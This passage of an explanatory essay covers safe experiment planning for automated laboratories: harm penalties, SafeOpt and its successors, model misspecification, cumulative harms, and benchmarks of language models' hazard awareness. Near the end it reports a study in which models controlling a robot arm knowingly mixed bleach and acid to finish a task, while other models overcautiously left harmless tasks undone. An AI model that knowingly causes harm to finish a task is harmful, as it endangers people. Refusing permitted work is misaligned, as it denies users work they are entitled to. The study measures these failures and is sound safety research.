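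All these comparisons assume that the researchers know the true dose-response curve, including the maximum tolerated dose. In a real trial, they have to estimate that maximum from the patients they treat. Sverdlov and colleagues offer their designs as benchmarks and leave versions that estimate it during the trial to future work.

### When the information falls short of the prediction

Harm is weighed against the information that the model predicts, but real experiments can deliver less. Cui and colleagues planned toxicology experiments on sea urchin embryos. In the summer of 2022, a toxicologist chose the doses by experience, and statisticians then used the results to calculate optimal doses for three later rounds. The toxicologist's doses were the most efficient for estimating the whole dose-response model, whichever round's estimates the statisticians used for the comparison. Two of the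 calculated designs did better at the narrower task of estimating the dose that deforms half the embryos.

The researchers suspect that the embryos had changed genetically between rounds. The estimated dose that deforms half of them fell roughly tenfold from summer to December, so doses chosen for the summer embryos were wrong for the winter ones. If a similar change in the chemist's laboratory meant that the drastic test gave only half its predicted information, the break-even penalty would be 17 bits instead of 40. A planner using a penalty of 30 bits would then run the test when it should not.

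The study also shows how much the exchange rate between harm and information depends on who or what is harmed. The statisticians assigned 22.5% of the observations in one round to a dose of 10,000 units, chosen to kill every embryo, because toxicologists need data from that end of the curve. They set no penalty for an embryo's death. No trial would give patients such a dose, although the mathematics of the curve would be the same.

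At the 2019 World Statistics Congress, Alam and colleagues reported that the penalty of Dragalin and Fedorov improved the treatment of patients during a trial less than they had expected. One likely reason is that the penalty only divides the information, so a dose that reveals little about the curve scores low, however good it is for the patient who gets it.

They therefore gave treatment a score of its own:

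w · (information score) + (1 − w) · (probability of success)

They scale each part by its highest possible value, so neither dominates because of its units. Setting the weight w to 1 reproduces the information-only design, with or without the penalty. With a weight of 0, every patient gets the dose that looks most likely to succeed. In their simulations, the combined score improved both the treatment of patients and the choice of the final dose. Adding the old penalty to it helped only slightly.

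The best weight varied with the shape of the dose-response curve, which nobody knows before the trial. Alam and colleagues suggest starting with a middle value, or adjusting the weight once the results indicate where the best dose lies. Adjusting the weight makes it depend partly on the model's estimates, so an error in those estimates can change both the predicted harm and the weight given to it.

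## Whether the model can tell where the danger lies

Prices on harm and learned safety constraints both rely on the model's estimate of the danger, and neither can correct that estimate if it is wrong. The chemist and her colleagues could agree on exactly what a reactor is worth and still lose it because their model estimated the risk of destroying it at 0.2% when it was 20%.

The planner has to infer the risk of an untried experiment from earlier results at other settings. This requires an assumption about how much the safety margin can change from one setting to the next, and the learned constraints are unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

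### Two measures of smoothness

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on two assumptions of this kind. One is the Lipschitz constant, which here is the chemist's upper limit of 0.5 bar per degree on how fast the pressure rises with temperature. If she sets it too low, an experiment can exceed the pressure limit, and if she sets it too high, the safe set stays small. But the constant is in units she understands, so she can compare it with what she knows about the reaction.

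The other assumption concerns the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm, which measures how large and uneven the function is relative to the Gaussian process's kernel. The kernel is a formula for how similar the outputs at two settings should be, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives two nearby temperatures a similarity of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as about 1.03. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least about 4.5, because its outputs differ greatly where the kernel gives a high similarity.

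The norm matters because it determines how wide the confidence intervals have to be. If each interval extends a certain number of standard deviations either side of the prediction, a valid choice for that number is

width = N + (R/s) · √( ln det(I + K/s²) − 2 ln δ )

Here N is an upper bound on the norm, R is a bound on the size of the noise, and s is the noise standard deviation that the Gaussian process assumes. K is the table of similarities between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The intervals then contain the whole function throughout the campaign with probability at least 1 − δ. If R equals s and δ is 1%, the second term is at least 3, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a width of more than 13.

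If N is too low, the intervals are too narrow and the true function can fall outside them, so the planner may class a dangerous setting as safe. Raising N widens the intervals, and if it is too high, the planner can't confirm the safety of anything beyond the safe seed. The kernel can also be wrong. If it is suited to functions that change much more slowly than the true one, the true function may not have a finite norm, in which case no value of N is high enough.

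Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a bound on the norm from what they know about a system. Measurements give only a lower bound, because they show how much a function must bend to pass through the data, but it could bend much more between the data points.

### Ten thousand runs with the usual shortcut

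Most programmers avoid the problem by fixing the width at 2, 3 or 4. This removes the theoretical guarantee, but the results have often looked good. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists quadrotors, rotating drives and walking robots among the machines that engineers have tuned with SafeOpt and its variants.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a team at RWTH Aachen University tested the shortcut on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, which they had generated themselves so that they knew the right answer. For each function, they simulated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether intervals with a width of 2 contained the entire function. An average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets per function failed. The standard deviation across the functions was 3,882,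 so large that the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and hardly ever for others.

An interval can miss the function at some point without causing an unsafe trial, so the team also ran SafeOpt itself. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was safe and part was unsafe. They set the Lipschitz constant to the true function's steepest slope plus 10%, so it was correct. On one function, with a width of 2, SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

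That function was the worst of the 100, and the average failure rate was much lower. The table gives both figures, along with results for different norm bounds and for LoSBO, the team's alternative. The planner's final result is scored on a scale where 0% is a setting right at the safety threshold and 100% is the true optimum.

| Planner | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial: average | Runs with an unsafe trial: worst function | Final result |
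|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set at 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set at 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

SafeOpt failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function when the norm was set at a quarter of its true value, although the team had set δ, the allowed failure probability, at 1%. The average failure rate across functions was 0.86%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to every function, and a laboratory with one reactor can't tell in advance whether its own function is closer to the average or the worst case.

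Using the correct norm prevented every violation, but almost a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the norm as a precaution raised that share to two-thirds. A laboratory that doesn't know the norm therefore can't just choose a very high value, because the planner may learn nothing.

In most engineering work, a bad parameter is a minor problem because someone can try a width of 2, see too many errors, and raise it to 3. The Aachen team stress that this isn't possible when even the first error matters, because the width keeps the trials safe, and finding out that it is too small means having an accident. SafeOpt is meant for these cases. If a robot can fall over a few times without damage, the team recommend methods that learn from crashes instead.

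These were artificial functions with a single adjustable setting, so the percentages don't predict how often a real reactor would fail. But they show that a correct theorem and a correct kernel are not enough to ensure safety when one number in the program is a guess.

### Relying on the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the norm from the safety calculation. If the planner has measured a value y at setting x, it classes another setting x′ as safe when

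y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the Lipschitz constant, d is the distance between the settings, and h is the safety threshold. For the chemist's 12-bar margin at 100 degrees, a gauge error of up to 1 bar shortens the first safe step from 24 degrees to 22.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but no longer to determine which settings are safe. The team can therefore adjust the width freely during a campaign, since a bad choice wastes only time. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only with high probability. However, it gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a setting close to the best reachable one. The team suspect that it would fail to explore properly in some cases, though they found none in their tests.

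The experiments use an E of twice the true noise bound. This larger allowance prevents false alarms, in which measurement noise makes a safe run near the threshold look like a violation and triggers an emergency stop.

LoSBO has the best results in every column of the table, but the comparison favours it because the team gave it a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, which no laboratory knows. They tested the effect of a wrong norm but not of a wrong Lipschitz constant.

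Suppose a side reaction begins in the chemist's reactor at 140 degrees, and above that temperature the margin shrinks by 1 bar per degree instead of 0.2. The pressure then reaches its limit at 144 degrees. With exact measurements and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the chemist goes from 100 degrees to 124, then 138, then 147, where the pressure is 3 bar over the limit. Her measurements at the first three temperatures fit a slope of 0.2, well within the 0.5 she had allowed.

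Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation. The chemist could do this if she knew about the side reaction. She can't safely estimate the constant from data, because the function is steep in the region she is trying to avoid. LoSBO improves on earlier methods by replacing an assumption that nobody can check with one that an expert can debate, but its safety still depends on the expert being right.

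### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) still uses the norm but estimates it during the campaign. The norm of the fitted curve tends to be lower than that of the true function and approaches it as measurements accumulate. *PACSBO* uses a neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, to predict the true function's norm from this trend.

To check the network's estimate, the software generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far. The estimate should be at least the average norm of these functions plus a statistical allowance. If it is still too low after repeated checks, the software multiplies it by a safety factor. The required minimum falls as data come in. For an example function with a true norm of 1, it was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

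In one test, the true norm was 2, but SafeOpt used a value of 0.4 and made unsafe trials as a result. PACSBO started with a similarly low value, corrected it, and stayed safe. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 15 trials without a failure.

The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues say this assumption is most likely to fail when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. A reactor that is stable at low temperatures but suddenly runs away at higher ones would fit that description early in a campaign.

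A later version, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), generates 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, and takes a value near the top as its estimate, instead of comparing averages. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two, while the chosen settings allowed about 20. On an example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1 and missed the best setting with an assumed norm of 25. The new method found the best setting without making unsafe trials.

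It also stayed safe on six simulated robot tasks and in 30 trials on a real pendulum. The pendulum trials are encouraging but few. Even if each had a 9% chance of failure, there would be about a 6% chance of completing all 30 without a failure.

The new method assumes that the true function is, in effect, another random draw from the same source as the artificial ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the source of real functions. Their 200 test functions were, like the artificial ones, sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test mostly shows that the method works when its assumption roughly holds. At the settings they used, the theorem guarantees a fully safe campaign with a probability of about 89%. A laboratory could require a higher probability, but the intervals would be wider.

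They also estimate the norm separately in small regions around the data to avoid excessive caution, because they expect functions to be roughest in the unsafe areas. In their example, a simple system is stable when one parameter is 0.9999 and unstable when it is 1.0001. The local estimates make exploration faster, but if hazards tend to begin abruptly, smooth results on the safe side are weak evidence about what happens just past the edge.

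### Capping the share of unsafe trials

Conformal prediction methods correct a model's intervals according to how often they have been wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses them to avoid any smoothness assumptions. Its planner keeps the share of unsafe trials in a campaign at or below a chosen limit, α, which must be above zero.

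The planner keeps a running score, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one. A higher score makes the intervals wider. Once the score reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide, so the planner can use only the safe seed until the score drops below 1. For example, in a campaign of 50 trials with α at 10%, a starting score of zero and the update rate from the paper's tests, if the first trial is unsafe, the planner must use the safe seed for the next seven trials.

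The proof requires only a safe seed and feedback on whether each trial was safe. Whatever the shape of the function, the planner can't exceed its allowance, because it returns to the seed before that happens. When measurements are noisy, the planner counts a trial as unsafe unless the measured margin is well above zero. For 90% reliability over a campaign of 25 trials, the margin must be at least about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

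The guarantee suits failures that a laboratory can tolerate repeatedly, such as ruined samples, but not an explosion that destroys the reactor, because the planner couldn't then return to the seed. In effect, tuning continues throughout the campaign. The planner also takes more risk when all goes well. If the score falls to zero, the width does too, and the planner then accepts any setting with a predicted margin of at least zero, even one with a 50% chance of being unsafe according to the model.

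In simulations with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt ran unsafe trials despite its guarantee of none, while the conformal planner kept the rate of unsafe trials within its targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The higher targets also led to better final results, because the planner could explore more. The same contrast appeared in film recommendations, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reports that a newer method also stays below its permitted rate of violations on film ratings and a chemical reaction. That method is cautious, as only a few of the violations it flags are real.

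### Tests on chemical processes

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a flow reactor in which the planner chose the temperature, between 140 and 200 degrees, and the acidity. A setting counted as unsafe if the reaction's selectivity, the share of converted material that becomes the wanted product, was lower than its yield. The conformal planner met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm of 3, met it only when the measurements were noisy enough, because noise widened the intervals and partly made up for the bad guess. An unsafe trial here meant a poor product, so the test provides little evidence about runaway reactions.

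*Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) compared four methods on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem in process engineering. The comparison showed practical limits unrelated to smoothness. SafeOpt and a related method, GoOSE, need a finite grid of settings, which is awkward when settings vary continuously. With 100 values for each of five settings, the grid would have ten billion points. In their standard forms, SafeOpt, GoOSE and a third method, StableOpt, also can't handle several safety limits at once, although some later variants of SafeOpt can. A real reactor usually has separate limits on temperature, pressure and concentration.

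In applications, safe optimisation seems to reduce violations without always eliminating them. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a reduction of about 80% in the tuning of an isotope-separation process. It also describes a planner for a photobioreactor, a vessel for growing organisms with light, that uses Cantelli's inequality instead of assuming a normal distribution. If the predicted margin is two standard deviations above zero, the chance of harm is 2.3% under a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 20%, which holds for a distribution of any shape. Lowering that bound to 1% would require a margin of about ten standard deviations. The bound is guaranteed only if the model's mean and standard deviation are correct.

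Process engineers can also use an ordinary feedback controller to manage the hazard. The controller holds the pressure at a setpoint, and the planner chooses only that setpoint. A bad model then reduces yield, but the pressure stays under control as long as the controller can react faster than the pressure rises.

### When the chosen data mislead the model

So far, the planner has had the right kind of model but the wrong numbers. Often the model's assumptions don't match the real system, which statisticians call misspecification. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification is doubly harmful in Bayesian experimental design, which uses the model to choose the data and then to interpret them.

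Suppose a chemist fits a straight line to a gently curved relationship. A planner that maximises EIG measures only at the two ends of the range, so the chemist can't see the bend in the data. If the curve is quadratic and the noise is negligible, the line's mean squared error across the whole range is six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread measurements.

Tang and colleagues split the prediction error into parts. Let f be the truth, g the best function that the model could represent, and ĝ the function it actually learned. Then

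average of (ĝ − f)² = average of (g − f)² + average of (ĝ − g)² + 2 · average of (g − f)(ĝ − g)

The first term is the model's built-in error, which no data can remove. The second comes from limited data. The third depends on whether the two errors have the same sign. If the best possible line is 1 bar too high at some temperature, the squared error is 2.25 when the learned line is another 0.5 bar higher, and 0.25 when it is 0.5 bar lower than the best one. The choice of experiments can therefore add to the model's built-in error or partly cancel it.

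The error also has a proven upper bound, which is proportional to the largest mismatch between the settings that matter in use and those in the data. If some setting is ten times as common in use as in the data, the bound is at least ten times as high as it would be with matching data.

Their remedy multiplies the EIG by two factors. One favours experiments that make the data more representative of later use. The other favours experiments where the current model disagrees with a second model trained differently on the same data. They tested this in three simulations: fitting a straight line to a curve, searching for hidden signal sources, and timing blood samples in a drug study. When the model was misspecified, their method predicted best in all three. In the signal search, the errors of the standard information-seeking planner rose slightly as it collected more data.

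A safety constraint makes this problem harder to fix. The bound assumes every setting has some chance of appearing in the data, but the constraint gives the excluded settings none. The data then can't represent the dangerous region, so the bound doesn't apply to the model's error there.

### Small errors at the edge of the safe set

An error in the hazard estimate does little harm if the planner stays far from the danger. But information-seeking planners tend to choose settings at the edge of the safe set, where small errors have large effects.

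The electrical sample from earlier shows how large. The model estimates that the sample burns at 100 volts, with a standard deviation of 10, and with α at 1% the planner chooses 77 volts. This table shows the true risk if the model is wrong:

| | Risk at 50 volts | Risk at 77 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 0.00003% | 1% |
| True mean is 90 volts | 0.003% | 9% |
| True standard deviation is 20 volts | 0.6% | 12% |

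A modest error raises the risk at the planner's chosen voltage to about ten times the level the laboratory agreed to. At 50 volts, the risk grows by a larger factor but stays below 1%.

Using the model to choose experiments makes its errors more dangerous. A safety constraint tends to exclude settings whose danger the model overestimates and admit those whose danger it underestimates, so the settings at the edge of the safe set are disproportionately ones that are more dangerous than predicted. A penalty for predicted harm has the same effect, because it favors experiments whose risk the model underestimates.

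Defenders of constraints can answer that extra caution often gives up little information. If the laboratory lowers α to 0.1%, the planner chooses 69 volts and loses only 0.15 bits. If the true mean is 90 volts, the risk is then 1.8% instead of 9%. This is a good argument for strict limits when the model is slightly wrong, but it doesn't help with a hazard like the side reaction at 140 degrees, because a model fitted only to data with a gentle slope may assign almost no probability to a sudden change.

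### What a laboratory could measure

The most direct test is to compare the rate of violations with the stated α. If a planner's stated risk is at most 1% per trial, the laboratory should record the predicted risk before each run and count how many runs are unsafe. Even with no violations, it takes 299 trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

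Safe runs can provide evidence much sooner if the laboratory records the size of each margin as well as whether the run was safe. The model predicts every margin with a standard deviation, and about 5% of the results should fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction. If the true errors are twice as large as the model predicts, about 32% will. In 50 runs, that is 16 such results instead of two or three, so the chemist can discover that her intervals are too narrow without an accident. She should check the runs at the edge of the safe set separately, since good predictions in the interior could hide bad ones at the edge.

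A planner that never leaves its seed would also score well on violation rates alone, so the laboratory should report how often the planner fails to get started and how much of the truly safe range it eventually reaches. If the laboratory tests several reactions, it should report the result for the worst one as well as the average, as the Aachen team did.

A rehearsal could supply the tuning phase that SafeOpt lacks. The chemist could set the planner's limit to 8 bar, which the reactor reaches at about 120 degrees, instead of the real limit of 16 bar. Slightly exceeding the lower limit would do no harm, so she could count violations, compare them with α, and adjust the width or the Lipschitz constant before working near the real limit. She would still have to assume that the reactor behaves as smoothly near 16 bar as it does near 8, because a rehearsal around 120 degrees wouldn't reveal a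 side reaction that starts at 140.

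## Harms nobody listed and harms that cannot be undone

Penalties, constraints and operating limits act only on harms that somebody listed, however well the model predicts everything else. The chemist can learn from a rehearsal at 8 bar that her pressure model is wrong, but she won't learn that the reaction's waste is poisonous, because her model has no variable for waste. Her experiment would therefore have no penalty for producing that waste and no limit on how much it produces.

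The sceptics' case is somewhat stronger here, because a learner that copies a chemist can pick up precautions that nobody has written down. *Safe-SDL* points out that a trained chemist recognises the signs of a coming runaway reaction, but an automated laboratory can't unless someone builds that knowledge into it. A physical barrier such as a blast shield helps in a different way, because it stops fragments from any explosion it is strong enough to withstand, including one that nobody predicted.

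### Dials and open protocols

How complete a list of harms can be depends on what the planner can choose. Suppose it sets only the temperature, pressure and concentration in one reactor, always with the same reagents. Ten levels of each give 1,000 possible experiments. Engineers can examine the most extreme combinations of settings, read the vessel's rating and the reagents' safety sheets, and work out what happens if each part fails. They may still miss something, but the apparatus stays the same, so what they learn from one mishap applies to the next run.

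A language model that writes whole protocols has no fixed range like this. With 200 chemicals on the shelf, it can choose among 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, too many for anyone to review, before it decides on amounts, temperatures or the order of steps. King notes that self-driving laboratories increasingly use language-model agents as interfaces to their software, documentation and protocols, which brings more of these laboratories closer to having no fixed range.

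*PUDA (2026)* describes a control system for self-driving laboratories that falls between the two. Its agent assembles a protocol from named commands and chooses their settings, but it can't rewrite the code that drives each device during an experiment. The software can also check the protocol's structure and confirm that every command exists. These limits prevent many ways of breaking a machine, but they still allow harmful combinations of commands. With twenty commands, a ten-step protocol has about ten trillion possible sequences, and adding acid and adding bleach can each be harmless alone but release toxic chlorine gas when combined.

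The system also returns errors to the agent so that it can revise its protocol. This helps when a device has come unplugged. But if the agent keeps revising a rejected protocol until it passes the safety check, the result may be just as dangerous in a way the check doesn't cover.

### How a penalty can move the harm elsewhere

Adding a penalty for one harm may make the planner switch to an experiment that it would otherwise never have chosen, because that experiment's harms carry no penalty. Suppose the chemist has two more ways to test her hypotheses. One uses a toxic metal tracer, gives the right answer 97% of the time and produces 2 litres of poisonous waste. The other runs the raw mixture through a spectrometer that several groups share. It gives the right answer 95% of the time and leaves a residue that spoils other people's measurements. Neither endangers the reactor.

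| Test | EIG, nothing priced | Score with reactor priced at 100 bits | Score with waste also priced at 0.5 bits per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Drastic | 0.919 | −1.081 | −1.081 |
| Toxic tracer | 0.806 | 0.806 | −0.194 |
| Shared spectrometer | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

With no penalties, the planner runs the drastic test. It switches to the tracer when the chemist adds a penalty for the reactor, and to the spectrometer when she also adds one for the waste. It returns to the mild test only when she sets the penalty for the residue above about 0.6 bits.

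Each penalty prevents the harm it applies to, but the total harm can still rise. If the reactor costs 1,000 units, the drastic test's expected damage is 20 units. If the tracer waste costs 30 units to clean up, using the tracer instead to avoid the penalty for reactor damage increases the expected damage by half.

A constraint can do the same. Limiting the chance of losing the reactor to α = 1% rules out the drastic test, and so does a controller that blocks runs above 16 bar. In either case, the tracer has the next highest score. The ceiling of H/λ on expected accidents doesn't help, because it applies only to accidents that carry the penalty λ.

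*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of AI models that control robots, connects hazards of this kind to a problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. An agent with a harmless goal can do damage through parts of its surroundings that the goal doesn't mention. In the example, the planner's score doesn't include the measurements of the spectrometer's other users.

### Why a check on each experiment misses slow harm

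Some known harms get past safety checks because no single experiment causes them. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes a fire that destroyed a laboratory but injured no one. Staff used a fume cupboard so continuously that there was no time for scheduled maintenance. The fire-retarding coating on its back panel wore away and exposed the resin underneath, which ignited during an acid digestion. WorkSafe doesn't describe the laboratory as automated, but one of the main reasons to automate a laboratory is to run it for long periods without interruption.

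Suppose each digestion removes 0.05% of the original coating. Every run satisfies a rule that no run may remove more than 1%, yet the coating is gone after 2,000 runs. A laboratory that does four digestions a day uses up the coating in 500 days, and an annual inspection would find about a quarter of it left. An automated laboratory that does 40 a day uses it up in 50 days, long before the first annual inspection.

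Delayed harm also makes a planner that learns p(x) from results underestimate the risk, because it records each run as safe when the run ends. If a waste bottle bursts three weeks later, the planner has already learned from hundreds of apparently safe runs that adding to the bottle is harmless, and its data don't connect the burst to any of them. The University of Texas's list of laboratory incidents includes an unstable waste mixture and dry picric acid. Picric acid is usually stored wet because it can explode when dry, and it may dry out long after the experiment it was bought for.

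Adding a harm to the list after it happens is too late if the harm is irreversible. A chemist whose run clogs a filter can list that harm and carry on, but listing the release of a dangerous organism won't undo it. Even when both harms are on the list, a limit on each run's probability of harm treats them alike.

A better constraint would apply to the laboratory's later condition as well as to the run:

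maximise EIG(x), subject to P(every limit holds until time T, given x) ≥ 1 − α

This resembles the guarantee that the barrier functions in *Safe-SDL* are meant to provide. For the fume cupboard, the state would have to include the remaining coating, w, with a limit such as w ≥ 20%. Before each run, the software would check that losing another 0.05% would still leave w at 20% or more. The laboratory would then stop for maintenance after 1,600 runs, even though every run does the same amount of damage.

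To write such a constraint, the chemist has to name everything that builds up or runs down, such as waste, residue and wear, and choose T. A week is too short for the waste bottle, and a year may be too short for a chemical that seeps into groundwater. She also has to specify what happens after the run, because stopping isn't always safe. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe software that halts an experiment when a command breaks a rule. They warn that halting can leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it.

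To prevent irreversible harm, the chemist could require that the laboratory be able to return to its earlier condition within a day of any experiment. This would rule out an experiment that leaves residue in the spectrometer if cleaning it takes a week, even if nobody had thought of residue. But the rule works only if someone predicts the spectrometer's condition before the experiment and checks it afterwards, so the chemist has to list what to measure instead of listing harms. She also needs exceptions for the material that every experiment permanently uses up.

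### What language models know about laboratory hazards

A language model that recognised hazards well could add some that a list omits while it writes or checks a protocol. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. The best, GPT-4o, answered about 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to name the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. They were weakest at spotting improper operation of equipment, averaging 53%.

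In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for naming hazards, partly because it listed more of them, but it scored lower than GPT-4o when both had to list the same number. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

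*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real scenes. A robot's cameras recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. More than 30 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also had to list the unsafe factors, identify the hazards and plan what to do, and the safety score combines ten measures of these open-ended answers.

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Safety score (out of 100) | Accuracy on riskier tasks |
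|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 77.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of the models in the main results, but it underestimated the danger in a third of the riskier tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o did equally well on multiple choice but differed by almost ten points on safety, so multiple-choice results are a poor guide to safety scores. Sun and colleagues also found that models tend to focus on opaque, high-contrast objects and overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory.

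On average, GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors the human annotators had listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. The others could be false alarms or real hazards that the annotators missed. Both count as mistakes because the score is based on the annotators' list.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, asked eight models what was happening in real experiments and what to do next, often from photographs. Most of the 756 questions concern ordinary laboratory decisions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8%. On a subset of 100 questions it scored 43.7%, while five PhD participants averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. At these scores, neither the model nor a trained chemist is reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

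*Labference (2026)* tests whether a robot's next choice follows from what has just happened. If the target weight is 200 grams and the scale reads 150, the robot should add 50. If that weight misses the pan, the scale still reads 150 and the robot should add 50 again. In ten trials, a system driven by a GPT model always chose the correct weight but completed the task only eight times, partly because it dropped things. Other robot-control models sometimes moved the wrong weight. A robot that doesn't notice a failed step will judge the next one from a mistaken idea of the current state. However, *Labference* doesn't measure hazard recognition, and ten trials is a small sample.

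### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

Hazard questions test what a model knows, but not how it behaves when it has a task to finish or earns a higher score for more information. *SayDo*, from November 2026, comes closest to testing behavior. Alt gave six models harmless-sounding instructions for six laboratory tasks and five household ones, each set in a scene that contained a hazard. One instruction was to make up a buffer from two stock bottles, which held bleach and hydrochloric acid. In some versions the model only said what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a simulated robot arm. The information that revealed the hazard was always available.

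The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% when they controlled the robot arm. Three open-weight models caused the increase. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% across all versions, and two GPT-6 models stayed at or below 10%. But the GPT models were overcautious, and left 20% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished when they operated the arm.

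Not recognizing the hazard explains only some of the failures. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. DeepSeek noted that mixing the two bottles would release chlorine gas, poured anyway, and reported: "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." When Alt added a safe way to complete the task, unsafe actions by models operating the robot fell from 40% to 25%. He suggests that some of the unsafe actions come from a drive to finish the task rather than indifference to the hazard.

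An information objective could create a similar drive, but none of these studies tested one. A direct test would score a model by the bits of information it gains, let it choose between a hazardous experiment and a safe but less informative one, and vary how much more informative the hazardous one is. If models chose the hazardous experiment more often as that difference grew, recognising the hazard would not be enough to keep them from choosing it.

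### Accidents on record

The documented damage in self-driving laboratories is mostly mundane. The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia has a powder dispenser with a software-controlled glass door. Wattoo and colleagues report that the door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. From three months of recorded commands, existing scripts, and conversations with the laboratory's researchers, they compiled eleven general safety rules and four specific to the laboratory. They acknowledge that an exhaustive set is hard to write.

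The RABIT software caught every violation its developers staged to test a rule. They then asked a collaborator to introduce mistakes into the scripts, like those an inexperienced programmer might make. One mistake sent one robot arm into another, and RABIT raised no alarm. It needed both arms' positions in a single coordinate system to detect such a collision, but the team's attempt to create one had an average error of 3 centimetres. They now let only one arm move at a time or give each arm its own space.

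Smaller errors are probably far more common than the published record suggests. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* says that robots' handling errors can be relatively common, although many automated workflows assume that every step succeeds. Veeramani and colleagues say that a mobile robot may drop a vial without detecting it. Automation can also make familiar accidents worse. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues point out that a mobile robot's lithium battery could make a nearby fire more severe.

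A brief search of published papers and incident reports found no case in which an information objective caused harm. The accidents it found came from programming slips, worn equipment and ordinary handling. This is only weak evidence that information-seeking is safe, because few self-driving laboratories seek information for its own sake, many handle small quantities, and nobody seems to publish a complete record of accidents in these laboratories. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that studies report the error rate for each step, how the system failed and whether it recovered.

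### How ordinary laboratories cope

Defenders of penalties and safety limits can reply that no laboratory has ever had a complete list of hazards. Chemists who make new substances cope by starting with small amounts, scaling up in stages and telling each other what went wrong. *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures* (Akitsu and Nakane, 2024) collects this kind of experience, with comments from graduate students and advice on who should take care.

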